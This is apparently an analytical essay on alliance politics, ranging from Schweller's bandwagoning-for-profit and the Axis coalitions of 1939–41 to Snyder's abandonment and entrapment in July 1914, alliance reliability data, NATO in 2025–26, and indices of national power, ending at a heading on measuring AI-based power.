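A revisionist leader may reward a state to keep it from joining the other side, even if the leader does not need that state's army. Schweller calls this blocking. It qualifies the size principle, since a partner that a coalition does not need to win may still be worth rewarding if it could make the opposing coalition strong enough to win.

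### The Axis and the pact of August 1939

The states that joined or considered joining Germany had different mixtures of ambition and fear.

| State | Main step | Gain sought | Threat faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Entered the war, 10 June 1940 | Control of the Mediterranean | British and French sea power |
| Soviet Union | Pact with Germany, 23 August 1939 | Eastern Poland, the Baltic region, Bessarabia | Germany, and Japan in the east |
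| Japan | Tripartite Pact, 27 September 1940 | European colonies in Southeast Asia | American economic pressure |
| Hungary | Tripartite Pact, 20 November 1940 | Land lost after the First World War | German displeasure, Romanian claims |
| Romania | Tripartite Pact, 23 November 1940 | Return of lost land | Soviet Union, Hungary, Bulgaria |
| Bulgaria | Tripartite Pact, 1 March 1941 | Greek and Yugoslav land | German troops on its border |
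| Spain | Stayed out | Gibraltar, French Morocco | British blockade |

In October 1936, Italy and Germany agreed to coordinate their foreign policies. The following month, Germany and Japan signed the Anti-Comintern Pact against international communism, and Italy joined the pact in 1937. In the Pact of Steel of 22 May 1939, Italy and Germany promised to fight alongside each other.

In 1936 Hitler told the Italian foreign minister that any change in the Mediterranean balance must favour Italy. Britain and France could not easily match this offer, because Italy's gains would come largely from them. Revisionist leaders often have this advantage in bidding for partners, because they can offer other countries' territory.

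Germany had the same advantage over Britain and France in Moscow. Britain and France were asking Stalin to join an alliance that might soon have to fight Germany, while Hitler offered him a non-aggression pact. A secret protocol to the pact gave the Soviet Union a free hand in eastern Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Bessarabia, then part of Romania, and a second agreement in September added most of Lithuania. Bienstock (1939) wrote that October that Europe had been as astonished only once before, in 1756, when France allied with its old enemy Austria.

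According to *Germany Divides the USSR from Britain and France, 1939*, Hitler made the offer for two reasons. If Britain and France fought for Poland, Soviet neutrality would weaken their blockade of Germany. He also thought losing Moscow might shock them into abandoning Poland. Germany could have beaten Poland without Soviet help, so this was a clear case of blocking.

It is harder to say whether Stalin acted from ambition or fear. The Soviet Union gained a great deal of land, including territory in eastern Poland that also served as a buffer. It also avoided a war with Germany while its army was fighting Japan on the Mongolian border. Schweller asks whether Stalin was bandwagoning to divert an attack or passing the buck to Britain and France, and whether these were not the same thing. He also quotes the historian Roy Douglas, who pointed out that Stalin's spoils could strengthen him against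 Hitler.

Schweller's evidence for ambition includes Stalin's reply to the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, in 1940. Cripps wanted Britain and the Soviet Union to restore the European balance of power. Stalin answered that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would oppose its return. But the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, described this conversation to the German ambassador, so Stalin may have chosen his words partly to reassure Hitler. The Red Army also more than doubled in size between 1939 and June 1941. Both motives were probably important, and neither explains the pact by itself.

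### Italy's timing and Spain's price

Despite the Pact of Steel, Italy stayed out of the war in September 1939. It attacked France on 10 June 1940, four days before German troops entered Paris. A simple calculation shows why an opportunist might wait. Suppose that a state expects to gain *S* if it joins the leader and the leader wins, and to lose *L* if the leader is defeated. Staying out has an expected cost of *T*, for example because the leader may punish it. The state should join when the leader's chance of winning, *p*, satisfies

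$$p>\frac{L-T}{S+L}$$

With *S* = 10, *L* = 50 and *T* = 0, a state does better by joining only if the leader's chance of winning exceeds 83%. If the state expects no spoils but would lose 20 by staying out, the threshold is 60%. If it has both motives, the threshold is 50%.

If the leader's chance of winning seems to be 95%, we would expect all three states to join, so joining is weak evidence of their motives. Italy's earlier refusal is more informative. It stayed out while the result was uncertain and entered when victory seemed close, as we would expect of a state that wanted spoils but had little immediate fear of Germany. Mussolini may have worried about how a victorious Germany would treat an ally that had not fought, but profit is the better explanation.

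The leader may no longer need a state that waits too long to join. If the leader cuts its offer from 10 to 4, the chance of winning needed to justify joining rises from 83% to 93%. Italy received only a small strip of French territory in the armistice of June 1940.

Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, had won the civil war with German and Italian help and joined the Anti-Comintern Pact in 1939. He offered to enter the war in June 1940 in return for territory in French North Africa, but Germany saw little need to agree. By the time he met Hitler at Hendaye on 23 October, Germany wanted Spanish help to capture Gibraltar. But Britain had survived the summer's air attacks, and its navy could cut off the food and oil that Spain imported.

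Franco wanted French Morocco, part of Algeria and large supplies of food, fuel and arms. Hitler did not want to promise him French colonies, because the French authorities there might then join Britain. Franco agreed in principle to enter the war but avoided setting a date, and in December he refused to enter in January. He wanted spoils as much as Mussolini did, but Germany was unwilling to meet his demands when victory looked near and couldn't offer him enough once victory looked less certain.

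Japan acted on the same opportunity as Italy. Germany's victories in May 1940 revived support for an alliance among the Japanese public, according to a historian whom Schweller quotes. The victories also left French and Dutch colonies in Asia poorly defended, and "Don't miss the bus" became a popular slogan. Japan had some defensive reasons for signing the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy, because it hoped the pact would discourage the United States from opposing its expansion. But its timing and its interest in Southeast Asia suggest that it signed mainly for gain.

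### Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria

Hungary had received three territorial rewards by the time it signed the Tripartite Pact in November 1940. Germany and Italy awarded it part of Slovakia in 1938. Germany let it take the rest of Carpatho-Ukraine, another part of Czechoslovakia, in March 1939. In August 1940 Germany and Italy gave it northern Transylvania, which belonged to Romania. Hungary had joined the Anti-Comintern Pact and left the League of Nations in early 1939, before Germany bordered it on several sides or controlled most of Europe. Profit explains this early alignment well, though by the end of 1940 turning back would have been dangerous.

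Romania is a much clearer case of fear. In the summer of 1940 it lost Bessarabia and northern Bukovina to the Soviet Union, northern Transylvania to Hungary and southern Dobruja to Bulgaria. Germany had helped impose some of these losses, but it was also the only power that could protect what remained. Schweller classifies Romania as a lamb, which fits its decision to side with Germany in 1940 better than its conduct in 1941, when it joined the invasion of the Soviet Union and recovered Bessarabia and northern Bukovina.

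Bulgaria was moved by both the prospect of territory and fear of Germany. Germany supported its recovery of southern Dobruja in September 1940 and later promised it access to the Aegean Sea at Greece's expense. Bulgaria still declined to sign the Tripartite Pact in November 1940. It signed on 1 March 1941, when a German army in Romania was ready to cross Bulgaria to attack Greece. Yugoslavia's experience soon showed how dangerous refusal could be. Its government signed on 25 March, officers overthrew it two days later, and Germany invaded on 6 April.

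Germany's promise of land probably made an alliance more attractive to Bulgaria, and Germany would not have needed to offer it if Bulgaria had acted only from fear. But Bulgaria did not sign in November, as it could have if it had wanted only territory. The arrival of German troops determined when it signed.

### The tripolar model

In *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), Schweller added the distribution of power to his account of states' ambitions. Using Correlates of War estimates that combine industrial production, population and military strength, he argued that the world had three poles, or leading powers, on the eve of the Second World War: the United States, the Soviet Union and Germany. He also made finer distinctions among revisionist states. Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, explains that the Soviet Union was now classed as a "fox", a moderately revisionist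 great power, while Italy and Japan were still jackals.

Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, uses an example to explain why the weakest of three poles should not join the strongest. Suppose A has 9 points of strength, B has 6 and C has 3, and the winners divide the loser's points in proportion to their own. If C helps A defeat B, C ends with 4.5 points and A with 13.5. If C helps B defeat A, C ends with 6 points and B with 12. Balancing therefore leaves C stronger, with a weaker remaining rival, than joining A would.

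The example assumes that C's side always wins. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, C can expect 3 points whichever side it joins (⅔ × 4.5 or ½ × 6), so balancing has no advantage, as in the earlier calculation for a third state choosing sides in a war.

Schweller analyzed the Soviet choice in 1939 in terms of the distribution of power within Europe. He regarded Germany and the Soviet Union as Europe's only two poles, because the United States was distant and had a small army. In his view, the Soviet Union could not safely rely on Britain and France to contain Germany, so its best policy was to balance. In a passage that Rose quotes, he argued that balancing would have confronted Hitler with a two-front war and might have led him to abandon his plans.

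Stalin instead made the pact with Germany. Schweller argues that Stalin did so because he mistook Britain and France for a third pole and expected them to fight Germany for years. If he had been right, the Soviet Union could have watched its rivals exhaust each other and gained a strong position in Europe with little sacrifice. But Germany defeated France within weeks of invading it in 1940, which ended that hope.

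This makes the model hard to refute, since it fits a Soviet decision to balance and, if a mistaken belief is added, a decision not to. It is also doubtful that the belief was mistaken. Motin thinks it "far-fetched" to call the 1930s tripolar, because Schweller's own figures for 1940 put France alongside Germany and the Soviet Union as a leading military power. On that reading, Stalin assessed the balance of forces reasonably well in 1939 but misjudged how the campaign in the west would go.

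In *Reconsiderations*, a blog post about the book, Peter T. (2016) raised a related problem with measuring power. The estimates ranked Britain well behind Germany, but Britain had a much stronger navy, great financial resources and the support of its empire. Germany was better prepared for a short war, while Britain had more resources for a long one, and Stalin could not have learned from a single score which kind to expect. Peter T. also argued that by adding so many kinds of state and strategy, Schweller made his theory closer to a description of events.

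### How the Soviet-German alignment broke

France's defeat changed the value of the pact for both sides. Germany no longer had to fear a major war on two fronts, so it had less reason to make concessions for Soviet neutrality. The Soviet Union could no longer rely on a long war in the west, and it now faced a much stronger Germany.

Germany and the Soviet Union then each moved into areas that the other considered important. In June 1940 the Soviet Union occupied the Baltic states and took Bessarabia, as their agreements allowed, but it also took northern Bukovina, which the agreements did not mention. In August Germany guaranteed what was left of Romania, and in September it began moving troops through Finland, which the protocol had assigned to the Soviet sphere.

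Molotov went to Berlin on 12 November 1940. Hitler and his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, proposed that the Soviet Union join the Tripartite powers and expand southwards towards the Indian Ocean. Molotov kept asking about Finland, Romania, Bulgaria and the Turkish Straits instead. On 25 November the Soviet government offered to join on several conditions. Germany would withdraw its troops from Finland, Bulgaria would sign a security treaty with Moscow, and the Soviet Union would receive a base near the Straits. Hitler never replied. He ordered final preparations for an invasion on 18 December and attacked on 22 June 1941.

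The dispute over spoils may not have caused the invasion. On 31 July 1940, more than three months before Molotov's visit, Hitler told his generals that he intended to attack the Soviet Union the following spring. He had written about conquering land in Russia since the 1920s. Soviet concessions in Berlin might have delayed the attack, but probably not for long. Schweller repeats A. J. P. Taylor's remark that the Soviet Union and the United States wanted only to be left alone, which is hard to reconcile with Stalin's demands in November 1940.

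Savic and Shirkey (2017), in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, argue that a revisionist state cannot easily convince others that it will stop after its next gain, because it may be seeking an agreement only to isolate its opponents and defeat them one by one. They use this to explain why states balance, but a revisionist's partners face the same problem. Stalin, for example, had helped remove Poland, which lay between the Soviet Union and Germany, in return for promises that nobody could enforce.

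Schweller's older examples show the same instability. France and Spain agreed in 1500 to divide the kingdom of Naples, quarrelled over it once they had conquered it, and fought wars in Italy for most of the next sixty years. Napoleon eventually attacked several of his own allies. States that want to keep an existing order can also fall out, as the Soviet Union and the Western Allies did after 1945, but they do not have to divide new territory during the war.

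Such quarrels do not always weaken the leader. Hungary and Romania both wanted all of Transylvania, and each hoped that loyalty to Germany would win it a better settlement. Germany could use their rivalry because neither was strong enough to challenge it. Germany could not manage the Soviet Union this way, because Stalin had an army large enough to back his own claims.

### How common is bandwagoning for profit?

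Schweller believes that bandwagoning is more common than Walt and Waltz suggest, partly because it rarely requires sacrifice. He gives many examples, but he chose them to illustrate his argument and did not count how often states had the chance to bandwagon and declined. His claim about sacrifice is also doubtful for the Second World War. Italy, Hungary and Romania all lost large armies and ended the war under foreign occupation, though their leaders had not expected this when they joined Germany.

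His examples from the period do not show that profit was the usual motive. He lists five states that profited from Germany's conquests (Italy, the Soviet Union, Japan, Hungary and Bulgaria) and five that he calls lambs (Czechoslovakia, Romania, Austria, Yugoslavia and France). Several of the lambs fit his definition of bandwagoning poorly, because it excludes states that submit to force. Many other European states hid by declaring themselves neutral. Savic and Shirkey describe the mixture of hiding and bandwagoning in East Central Europe as disastrous.

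But even a few states that join an aggressor for gain can matter greatly. Soviet neutrality allowed Germany to attack Poland, and later France, without a major eastern front. If Stalin had balanced against Germany, as balance-of-power theory would suggest, Hitler might not have gone to war in 1939. Schweller's argument therefore better explains how an aggressor becomes dangerous than what most states do.

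He says less about why some states become revisionist. Rose notes that he sometimes treats revisionism as the result of domestic politics and sometimes as a response to growing power without a matching share of territory or prestige. Relative strength alone is not enough to predict which states will join an aggressor.

### Signs that such a coalition is forming

The most useful early sign that a state will join an aggressor is a territorial claim that the aggressor can satisfy with another country's land. Hungary, Italy, Bulgaria and the Soviet Union all had such claims. The next signs to look for are rewards given in advance, such as the land Hungary received before it became a formal ally, and the aggressor arbitrating its partners' disputes. Leaving the institutions of the existing order is another warning sign. Germany, Japan, Italy and Hungary all left the League of Nations before they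 signed the Tripartite Pact.

States tend to become much more interested in joining an aggressor after it wins a battle or a diplomatic victory. A state that joins mainly for profit should then move forces towards the country it hopes to rob, while one that joins mainly from fear is more likely to keep strengthening its defences against its new partner, as the Soviet Union did.

Spain's territorial claims, close ties with Germany and membership in the Anti-Comintern Pact would have wrongly suggested that it would enter the war on Germany's side. Franco's agreement to fight at some later date committed him to little. Bulgaria's admission of German troops in March 1941 was much stronger evidence that it had joined Germany, because it could not easily make them leave.

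## July 1914 and the fears of being deserted or dragged into war

Members of an alliance worry that a partner will let them down, as Franco did Germany. They also worry that a partner who feels sure of their support may start a war they would have avoided. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984) called these dangers abandonment and entrapment, and argued that trying to reduce one usually increases the other.

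### Firm and loose support

A state's choice of how firmly to support its ally also affects their common opponent.

| | Firm support | Loose support |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of abandonment | Lower | Higher |
| Risk of entrapment | Higher, because the ally may take more risks | Lower |
| Bargaining power over the ally | Weaker | Stronger |
| Effect on the opponent | Deters it, but may provoke it | Reassures it, but may embolden it |

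Suppose that being abandoned would cost a state *A* and being entrapped would cost it *E*. If firm support cuts the chance of abandonment from 30% to 10% but raises the chance of entrapment from 5% to 20%, it is worthwhile when

$$0.20A > 0.15E$$

The state should then support its ally firmly if being abandoned would cost it more than three-quarters as much as being entrapped. Four things mainly shift this balance:

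- **Dependence.** A state that cannot defend itself alone has more to lose from abandonment, much as a country that relies on foreign AI chips has more to lose from a cut-off. Snyder distinguishes direct from indirect dependence. Austria-Hungary needed German troops against Russia. Germany could hold off Russia alone, but not if Russia had already conquered Austria-Hungary.
- **Explicitness.** A clear promise reassures the ally but gives up the leverage that comes from keeping it guessing. A precise treaty can also limit entrapment by listing the cases it does not cover. Leppo, in *Crafting Commitment*, treats precision as one of the tools states use to manage both fears.
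- **Shared interests.** Allies that have the same quarrel with an opponent can trust each other more. France cared little about Serbia, and Russia cared little about Morocco.
- **Alternatives.** A state with other possible partners suffers less if one deserts it, and it can threaten to leave.

Peh, Park and Paik (2026) note that in an unequal alliance, the weaker partner usually worries more about abandonment and the stronger one more about entrapment. But relative strength is only part of the explanation. Before 1914, France promised Russia more to tighten their alliance, while it asked Britain for a firmer promise. Snyder attributes this difference to France needing Russia more than Russia needed France, but needing Britain less than Britain needed France.

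### Five capitals in July 1914

In 1914 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance. France and Russia were also allied, and Britain had looser understandings with both. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo.

Most leaders in Vienna wanted to use the murder to crush Serbia, but they expected Russia to object. Germany had held them back during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, and they feared it would do so again, so they first sent an envoy to Berlin. Once they had Germany's promise of support, they gave Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. They had little reason to fear entrapment, since they were starting the war themselves.

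Berlin gave that promise on 5 and 6 July, and it was so broad that historians call it the "blank cheque". The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought Germany might lose its only reliable great-power ally if it refused. He began to show a fear of entrapment on the night of 29–30 July, when he urged Vienna to accept mediation and warned that Germany would not let Austria-Hungary drag it into a world war. But Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, was soon urging Austria-Hungary to mobilise against Russia.

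No treaty obliged Russia to defend Serbia. But Russia had backed down in 1909, after Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, and its ministers thought another retreat would ruin its position in the Balkans. Fear that France would desert it might have made Russia more cautious, but the French president, Raymond Poincaré, had just visited St Petersburg and confirmed the alliance. The tsar ordered general mobilisation on 30 July.

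French leaders had feared abandonment since the Moroccan crisis of 1911, when Russia gave them only lukewarm support against Germany. In 1912, during a crisis over Serbia, Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did, and his war minister complained that Russia was responding too weakly to Austria-Hungary. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder 1990) reports that some French officials preferred a war to begin in the Balkans, because Russia would then be certain to fight. The French also feared losing British support, and this fear made them more cautious. On 30 July 1914 they ordered their troops to stay ten kilometres from the German border so that Britain would not see France as the aggressor.

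Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, feared that a firm promise of support might encourage France and Russia to take more risks, and that a refusal might drive them away. According to Snyder, a state in this position wants to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its opponent without provoking it. Grey kept his position vague and gave Germany a clear warning only on 29 July. Snyder thinks the warning came too late to change German decisions, though it probably contributed to Bethmann Hollweg's brief attempt to restrain Vienna. Luigi Albertini thought an earlier statement could have prevented the war, but A. J. P. Taylor disagreed.

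### Why allies rushed in and later held back

Waltz blamed multipolarity both for states chaining themselves to reckless allies, as in 1914, and for states leaving others to stop Germany, as in the 1930s. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (a different Snyder) objected that a theory allowing both of these opposite policies cannot predict which one a state will choose. They added to the theory leaders' beliefs about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in war.

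If leaders think attacking is easy, they expect an ally to fall within weeks unless they help immediately. They promise support in advance and join the war at once, which Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging. If leaders think defending is easy, they expect the ally to hold out and the attacker to exhaust itself, so they can pass the buck by leaving the fighting to the ally. In a bipolar system, the superpowers have less reason to do either, since neither depends on its allies to survive and no other state can stop its rival.

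Russia's planning before 1914 supports this explanation. As late as 1910 the Russian general staff expected Germany's main attack to come east if war broke out over the Balkans, but it resisted a closer military commitment to France. The staff later concluded that Germany would attack France first. Russia then promised an early offensive, because it feared that France would collapse and leave it to face Germany alone. A state that balances only when it expects to be the next victim would have relaxed instead. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was ready. Germany moved two army corps from the west, which may have helped France slightly, but German forces also surrounded and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

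German war plans tied the alliances together even more tightly. The Schlieffen Plan sent most of the German army against France first. Any war with Russia would therefore spread to the west immediately, and Germany would need Austria-Hungary to keep the Russians busy in the meantime. Britain, protected by the Channel and its navy, could safely promise less.

After the four years of trench warfare in the First World War, leaders in the 1930s expected defenders to do well. Christensen and Snyder argue that Stalin overestimated both the strength of defence in general and the strength of Britain and France. One of his generals, back from the Spanish Civil War, had persuaded him that massed tanks could not break through.

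They also use the theory to explain why France refused to fight for Czechoslovakia in September 1938 but declared war over Poland a year later. In that year Germany had increased its forces in the west from only eight divisions to 35 and built much stronger fortifications. But Britain, which had offered no help in 1938, had since guaranteed Poland and was enlarging its army, and the French believed that France and Britain together could hold out against Germany.

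Some of these beliefs, however, were excuses. In 1938 the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that an attack on Germany's western fortifications would be long and bloody, but he told the British prime minister that a joint attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder accept that the wish to pass the buck shaped some French estimates, so those estimates were partly a result of buck-passing as well as a supposed cause of it. They also developed their explanation to fit the two world wars, so those wars cannot independently confirm it.

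### Governments that chose war

A government is entrapped only if it would otherwise have avoided the war. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted war in 1914, or at least willingly risked it to make Germany dominant in Europe. Glenn Snyder acknowledged this problem in a note. His basic model assumes that no state is aggressive but that none can be sure of the others' intentions. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder replied that even Fischer's followers accept that Germany did not want a *world* war. That may be too generous to Germany, because Fischer later argued that German leaders had been preparing for a major war since 1912.

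Whatever German leaders had planned before the assassination of Franz Ferdinand, they pressed Austria-Hungary to act quickly after it, knowing that Russia might respond, so it is hard to say that Austria-Hungary dragged them into the war. France had some choice too. On 31 July Germany asked France whether it would stay neutral in a war between Germany and Russia. But if France agreed, Germany planned to demand two French border fortresses as security, which would have left France more exposed to attack.

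Italy's behaviour shows that an alliance treaty did not force its members into war. Italy stayed neutral in August 1914, arguing that its treaty was defensive and that Austria-Hungary had attacked Serbia. It had territorial claims against Austria-Hungary and good reason to fear the British navy, so it was glad to have a justification for staying out. In 1915 it joined the other side.

The fear of losing an ally explains more about July 1914 than reluctant obedience to an alliance does. It helps explain Germany's blank cheque to Austria-Hungary and France's refusal to restrain Russia, but not why Vienna wanted war or why Berlin was so ready to risk one.

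### How often allies keep their promises

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, found that states kept their alliance commitments 74.5% of the time when war tested them. Earlier research had put the figure at about 25%. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and reported a rate of 50%.

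| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier research | Up to 1965 | Whether allies joined the war | About 25% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Specific promises that the war activated | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Specific promises that the war activated | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Promises to defend an ally | 41% |

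The first increase came from reading the treaties. Some alliances promise only neutrality or consultation, so an ally that stays out of the war has not broken its word. Others apply only to certain enemies or places. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023) gives the example of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, in which the United States promised to act only against communist aggression. That promise did not apply when India fought Pakistan in 1971, although the United States also had a separate agreement with Pakistan.

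The later fall comes mostly from the years after 1945. Storm counts 59 tests of alliances in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data before 1945 and 43 afterwards. Together with her percentages for defence pacts, these counts imply that allies kept about 36 of the 59 earlier promises (61%) but only six of the 43 later ones (14%).

One reason is that the data exclude alliances that prevent an attack. Suppose members of 80 strong alliances would keep their promises 90% of the time, and members of 20 weak ones 30% of the time. If all were tested, 78% would hold. But if enemies attack members of only 5% of the strong alliances and half of the weak ones, just 47% of those tested will hold. War tested 19% of active defence alliances after 1945, compared with 53% before, so this bias may well have grown.

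How often allies appear to keep their promises also depends on the coding rules. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count an ally as having fought only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, the United States sent warships, escorted supply convoys and gave Taiwan missiles, but it did not enter the war, so they code this as a broken promise. They also count two American failures in the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, because the United States had promised to defend both. But they leave out the only time NATO has invoked its promise of collective defence, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the attackers were not a state.

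Storm therefore recommends counting lesser forms of support. That makes sense when such support ends a crisis, as it may have done in 1958. But if any shipment of arms counted, almost no ally would be judged to have failed its partner, even if it left that partner to face an invasion alone.

*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* estimates from updated data that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two hundred years. It also finds that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members, but a few closely related cases account for much of that result. These rates depend too much on which alliances faced war to give a probability that NATO members would fulfill theirs.

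### How rarely allies have entrapped the United States

In 2011 Tongfi Kim distinguished entrapment from entanglement, a broader idea. An alliance entangles a state when it draws the state into a conflict, and entraps it only when the ally's aggressive behaviour is responsible. Kim argued that entrapment is rare. In 2015 Michael Beckley looked for entanglement in all 188 militarised disputes in which the United States took part between 1948 and 2010. According to Lind (2016) in *Article Review 52*, Beckley found possible signs of it in only 18, which belonged to five conflicts. *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley's summary in War on the Rocks, lists these conflicts as the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo.

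Lind objected that Beckley's definition of entanglement was too narrow. Beckley counted an intervention only if an alliance had drawn the United States in against its national interest. But American leaders often came to see their reputation among allies as a national interest in itself. In Vietnam, some argued that withdrawal would damage American credibility with Japan and NATO, even though NATO allies did not want the war. Beckley called this self-entrapment and did not count it as entanglement, whereas Lind thinks it is exactly how alliances entangle their members.

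She also pointed out that Beckley closely examined only the five conflicts that looked suspicious. American leaders talked about their credibility with allies before they intervened in Korea and during the Berlin and Cuban missile crises, none of which is on his list. The figure of 18 out of 188 also counts every dispute equally, so a minor naval incident has the same weight as Vietnam.

The low number may also show how carefully governments guard against entrapment. Beckley emphasised that the United States puts loopholes in its treaties, avoids costly commitments and restrains its allies. Most of its bilateral defence treaties require it only to act in accordance with its "constitutional processes". When it signed a treaty with Taiwan in 1954, it also got Taiwan to agree not to attack the mainland without American consent. A government with riskier allies or unconditional promises could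 not expect to avoid entrapment as easily.

Lind notes that Beckley's data cannot show how well these precautions work because they leave out every war that the United States avoided. Most of the disputes also date from the Cold War, when the United States was a superpower and so depended less on any single ally.

### NATO in 2025 and 2026

The same loopholes give allies reason to fear abandonment. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but requires each of the others to take only "such action as it deems necessary". After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, President Joe Biden promised to defend every inch of NATO territory. According to IGCC, a University of California research institute, Poland nonetheless raised its military budget by 60% and asked to host American nuclear weapons, while Latvia reintroduced conscription.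 But both countries had good reason to rearm against Russia even if they trusted Biden's promise.

American statements in 2025 made the doubts harder to dismiss. In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told allies that the United States could no longer focus primarily on European security. On his way to the NATO summit in The Hague in June, Trump said there were "numerous definitions" of Article 5. In the summit declaration, members reaffirmed their "ironclad commitment" to collective defence and agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence and related needs by 2035. In its National Defense Strategy of January 2026, the United States again asked European allies to take the main responsibility for their own conventional defence.

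Glenn Snyder's theory predicts that the allies most exposed to Russia will do the most to keep American support. Poland spent more than 4% of its GDP on defence in 2025, while Spain, which is far from Russia, sought an exemption from NATO's new spending target. But higher spending can also prepare a country to manage without the United States. Mannsperger (2026) argues that the change goes beyond budgets, and that NATO's centre is moving from the United States towards Europe.

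European governments' purchases would be more informative than their total spending. A government that mainly wants to please Washington can buy American aircraft, but one that expects to be abandoned needs to replace what the United States now supplies, such as satellite intelligence, long-range missiles and the command of large operations. Nuclear protection is the hardest to replace. In July 2025 Britain and France said they could coordinate their nuclear forces, which remain much smaller than Russia's.

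If Europe relied more on itself, abandonment would harm it less but could also become more likely, because the United States could withdraw troops with less fear that Russia would defeat its allies. European governments therefore have reason to build up their own forces before they encourage the Americans to leave. Denmark also has a problem that Snyder's two fears do not cover, because the ally it relies on for protection wants Greenland.

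## Measuring the power of states when it comes from AI

Any forecast of balancing needs a ranking of powers, because nobody can tell whether a state has joined the stronger side without knowing which side is stronger. AI capability is much harder to measure than the troops, satellites and missiles that European governments would lose if the United States withdrew from Europe.

### Three ways to rank states

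Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, explain why power is hard to observe. If power is A's ability to get B to do something B would not otherwise have done, an observer has to know what B would have done without A. Political scientists therefore usually measure resources and assume that influence follows from them.

The most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers the years 1816 to 2022 and uses six indicators: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military expenditure. A state's score is its average share of the world total:

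$$\text{CINC}_i=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}}{\sum_j x_{jk}}$$

Here *x<sub>ik</sub>* is the amount of indicator *k* that state *i* has. The scores add up to 1, so an analyst can find a coalition's strength by adding its members' scores, as in the earlier example of four powers.

The index favours large countries because two of its indicators count people, a third counts soldiers, and none measures wealth per head or the quality of weapons. In 2007 China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142, although the American economy was then about four times as large at market exchange rates. India came third, well ahead of Japan. A single data error can also greatly distort a country's score. An early version of the data gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million. Correcting this typing mistake lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05, according to Correlates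 of War.

Michael Beckley, who also studied how often allies entangle the United States, proposed an alternative in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He argued that a populous country spends much of its wealth on feeding, policing and protecting its own people, so what matters is what it has left over. His measure is

$$\text{GDP}\times\frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{population}}=\frac{\text{GDP}^2}{\text{population}}$$

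If two countries have equal economies, Beckley's measure ranks the one with fewer people higher. It puts nineteenth-century Britain ahead of China, which had a huge economy but lost both Opium Wars. Beckley found that his measure predicted the winners of wars and disputes since 1816 somewhat more often than GDP or CINC did.

In 2024, the United States had a GDP of about $29 trillion and 340 million people, and China had about $19 trillion and 1.4 billion people. By Beckley's formula, this makes the United States almost ten times as powerful. Adjusting for lower prices in China raises its GDP to about $38 trillion and reduces the ratio to 2.4. Because the formula squares GDP, a twofold difference in how GDP is measured becomes a fourfold difference in estimated power.

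Beckley's measure of power, GDP multiplied by GDP per capita, also works poorly for coalitions. Suppose a rich state has a GDP of 10 and a population of 1, and its poorer ally has a GDP of 10 and a population of 10. Separately they score 100 and 10, but treating them as one country gives 20²/11, or about 36, so the rich state would appear to lose most of its power by gaining an ally. Beckley designed the measure to compare two rivals, and it works better for that.

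Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the capability ratio, which is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both states' scores. They found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarised disputes end. They then used machine learning to find which combinations of the same underlying data went with victory, defeat or stalemate. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score predicted outcomes "an order of magnitude better". This must refer to the improvement over guessing, which was tiny for the capability ratio. A random guess among three outcomes is already right about a third of the time, so ten times as many correct predictions would be impossible.

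Using the better score, Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues and found, contrary to its conclusions, that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had most of the power. But their score describes pairs of states, so it does not measure the power of a coalition. It also depends on past disputes, which can't show how much an AI data centre is worth in a war.

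The choice of measure can change whether an alliance counts as balancing or bandwagoning. In 2007 the United States and Japan together had a CINC score of 0.185, which was less than China's. By that measure Japan had joined the weaker side, which Waltz defines as balancing. By Beckley's measure the United States was far stronger than China, so the same alliance was bandwagoning. Walt's definition avoids the problem because it depends on which country Japan found more threatening.

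### AI power by inputs, outputs and use

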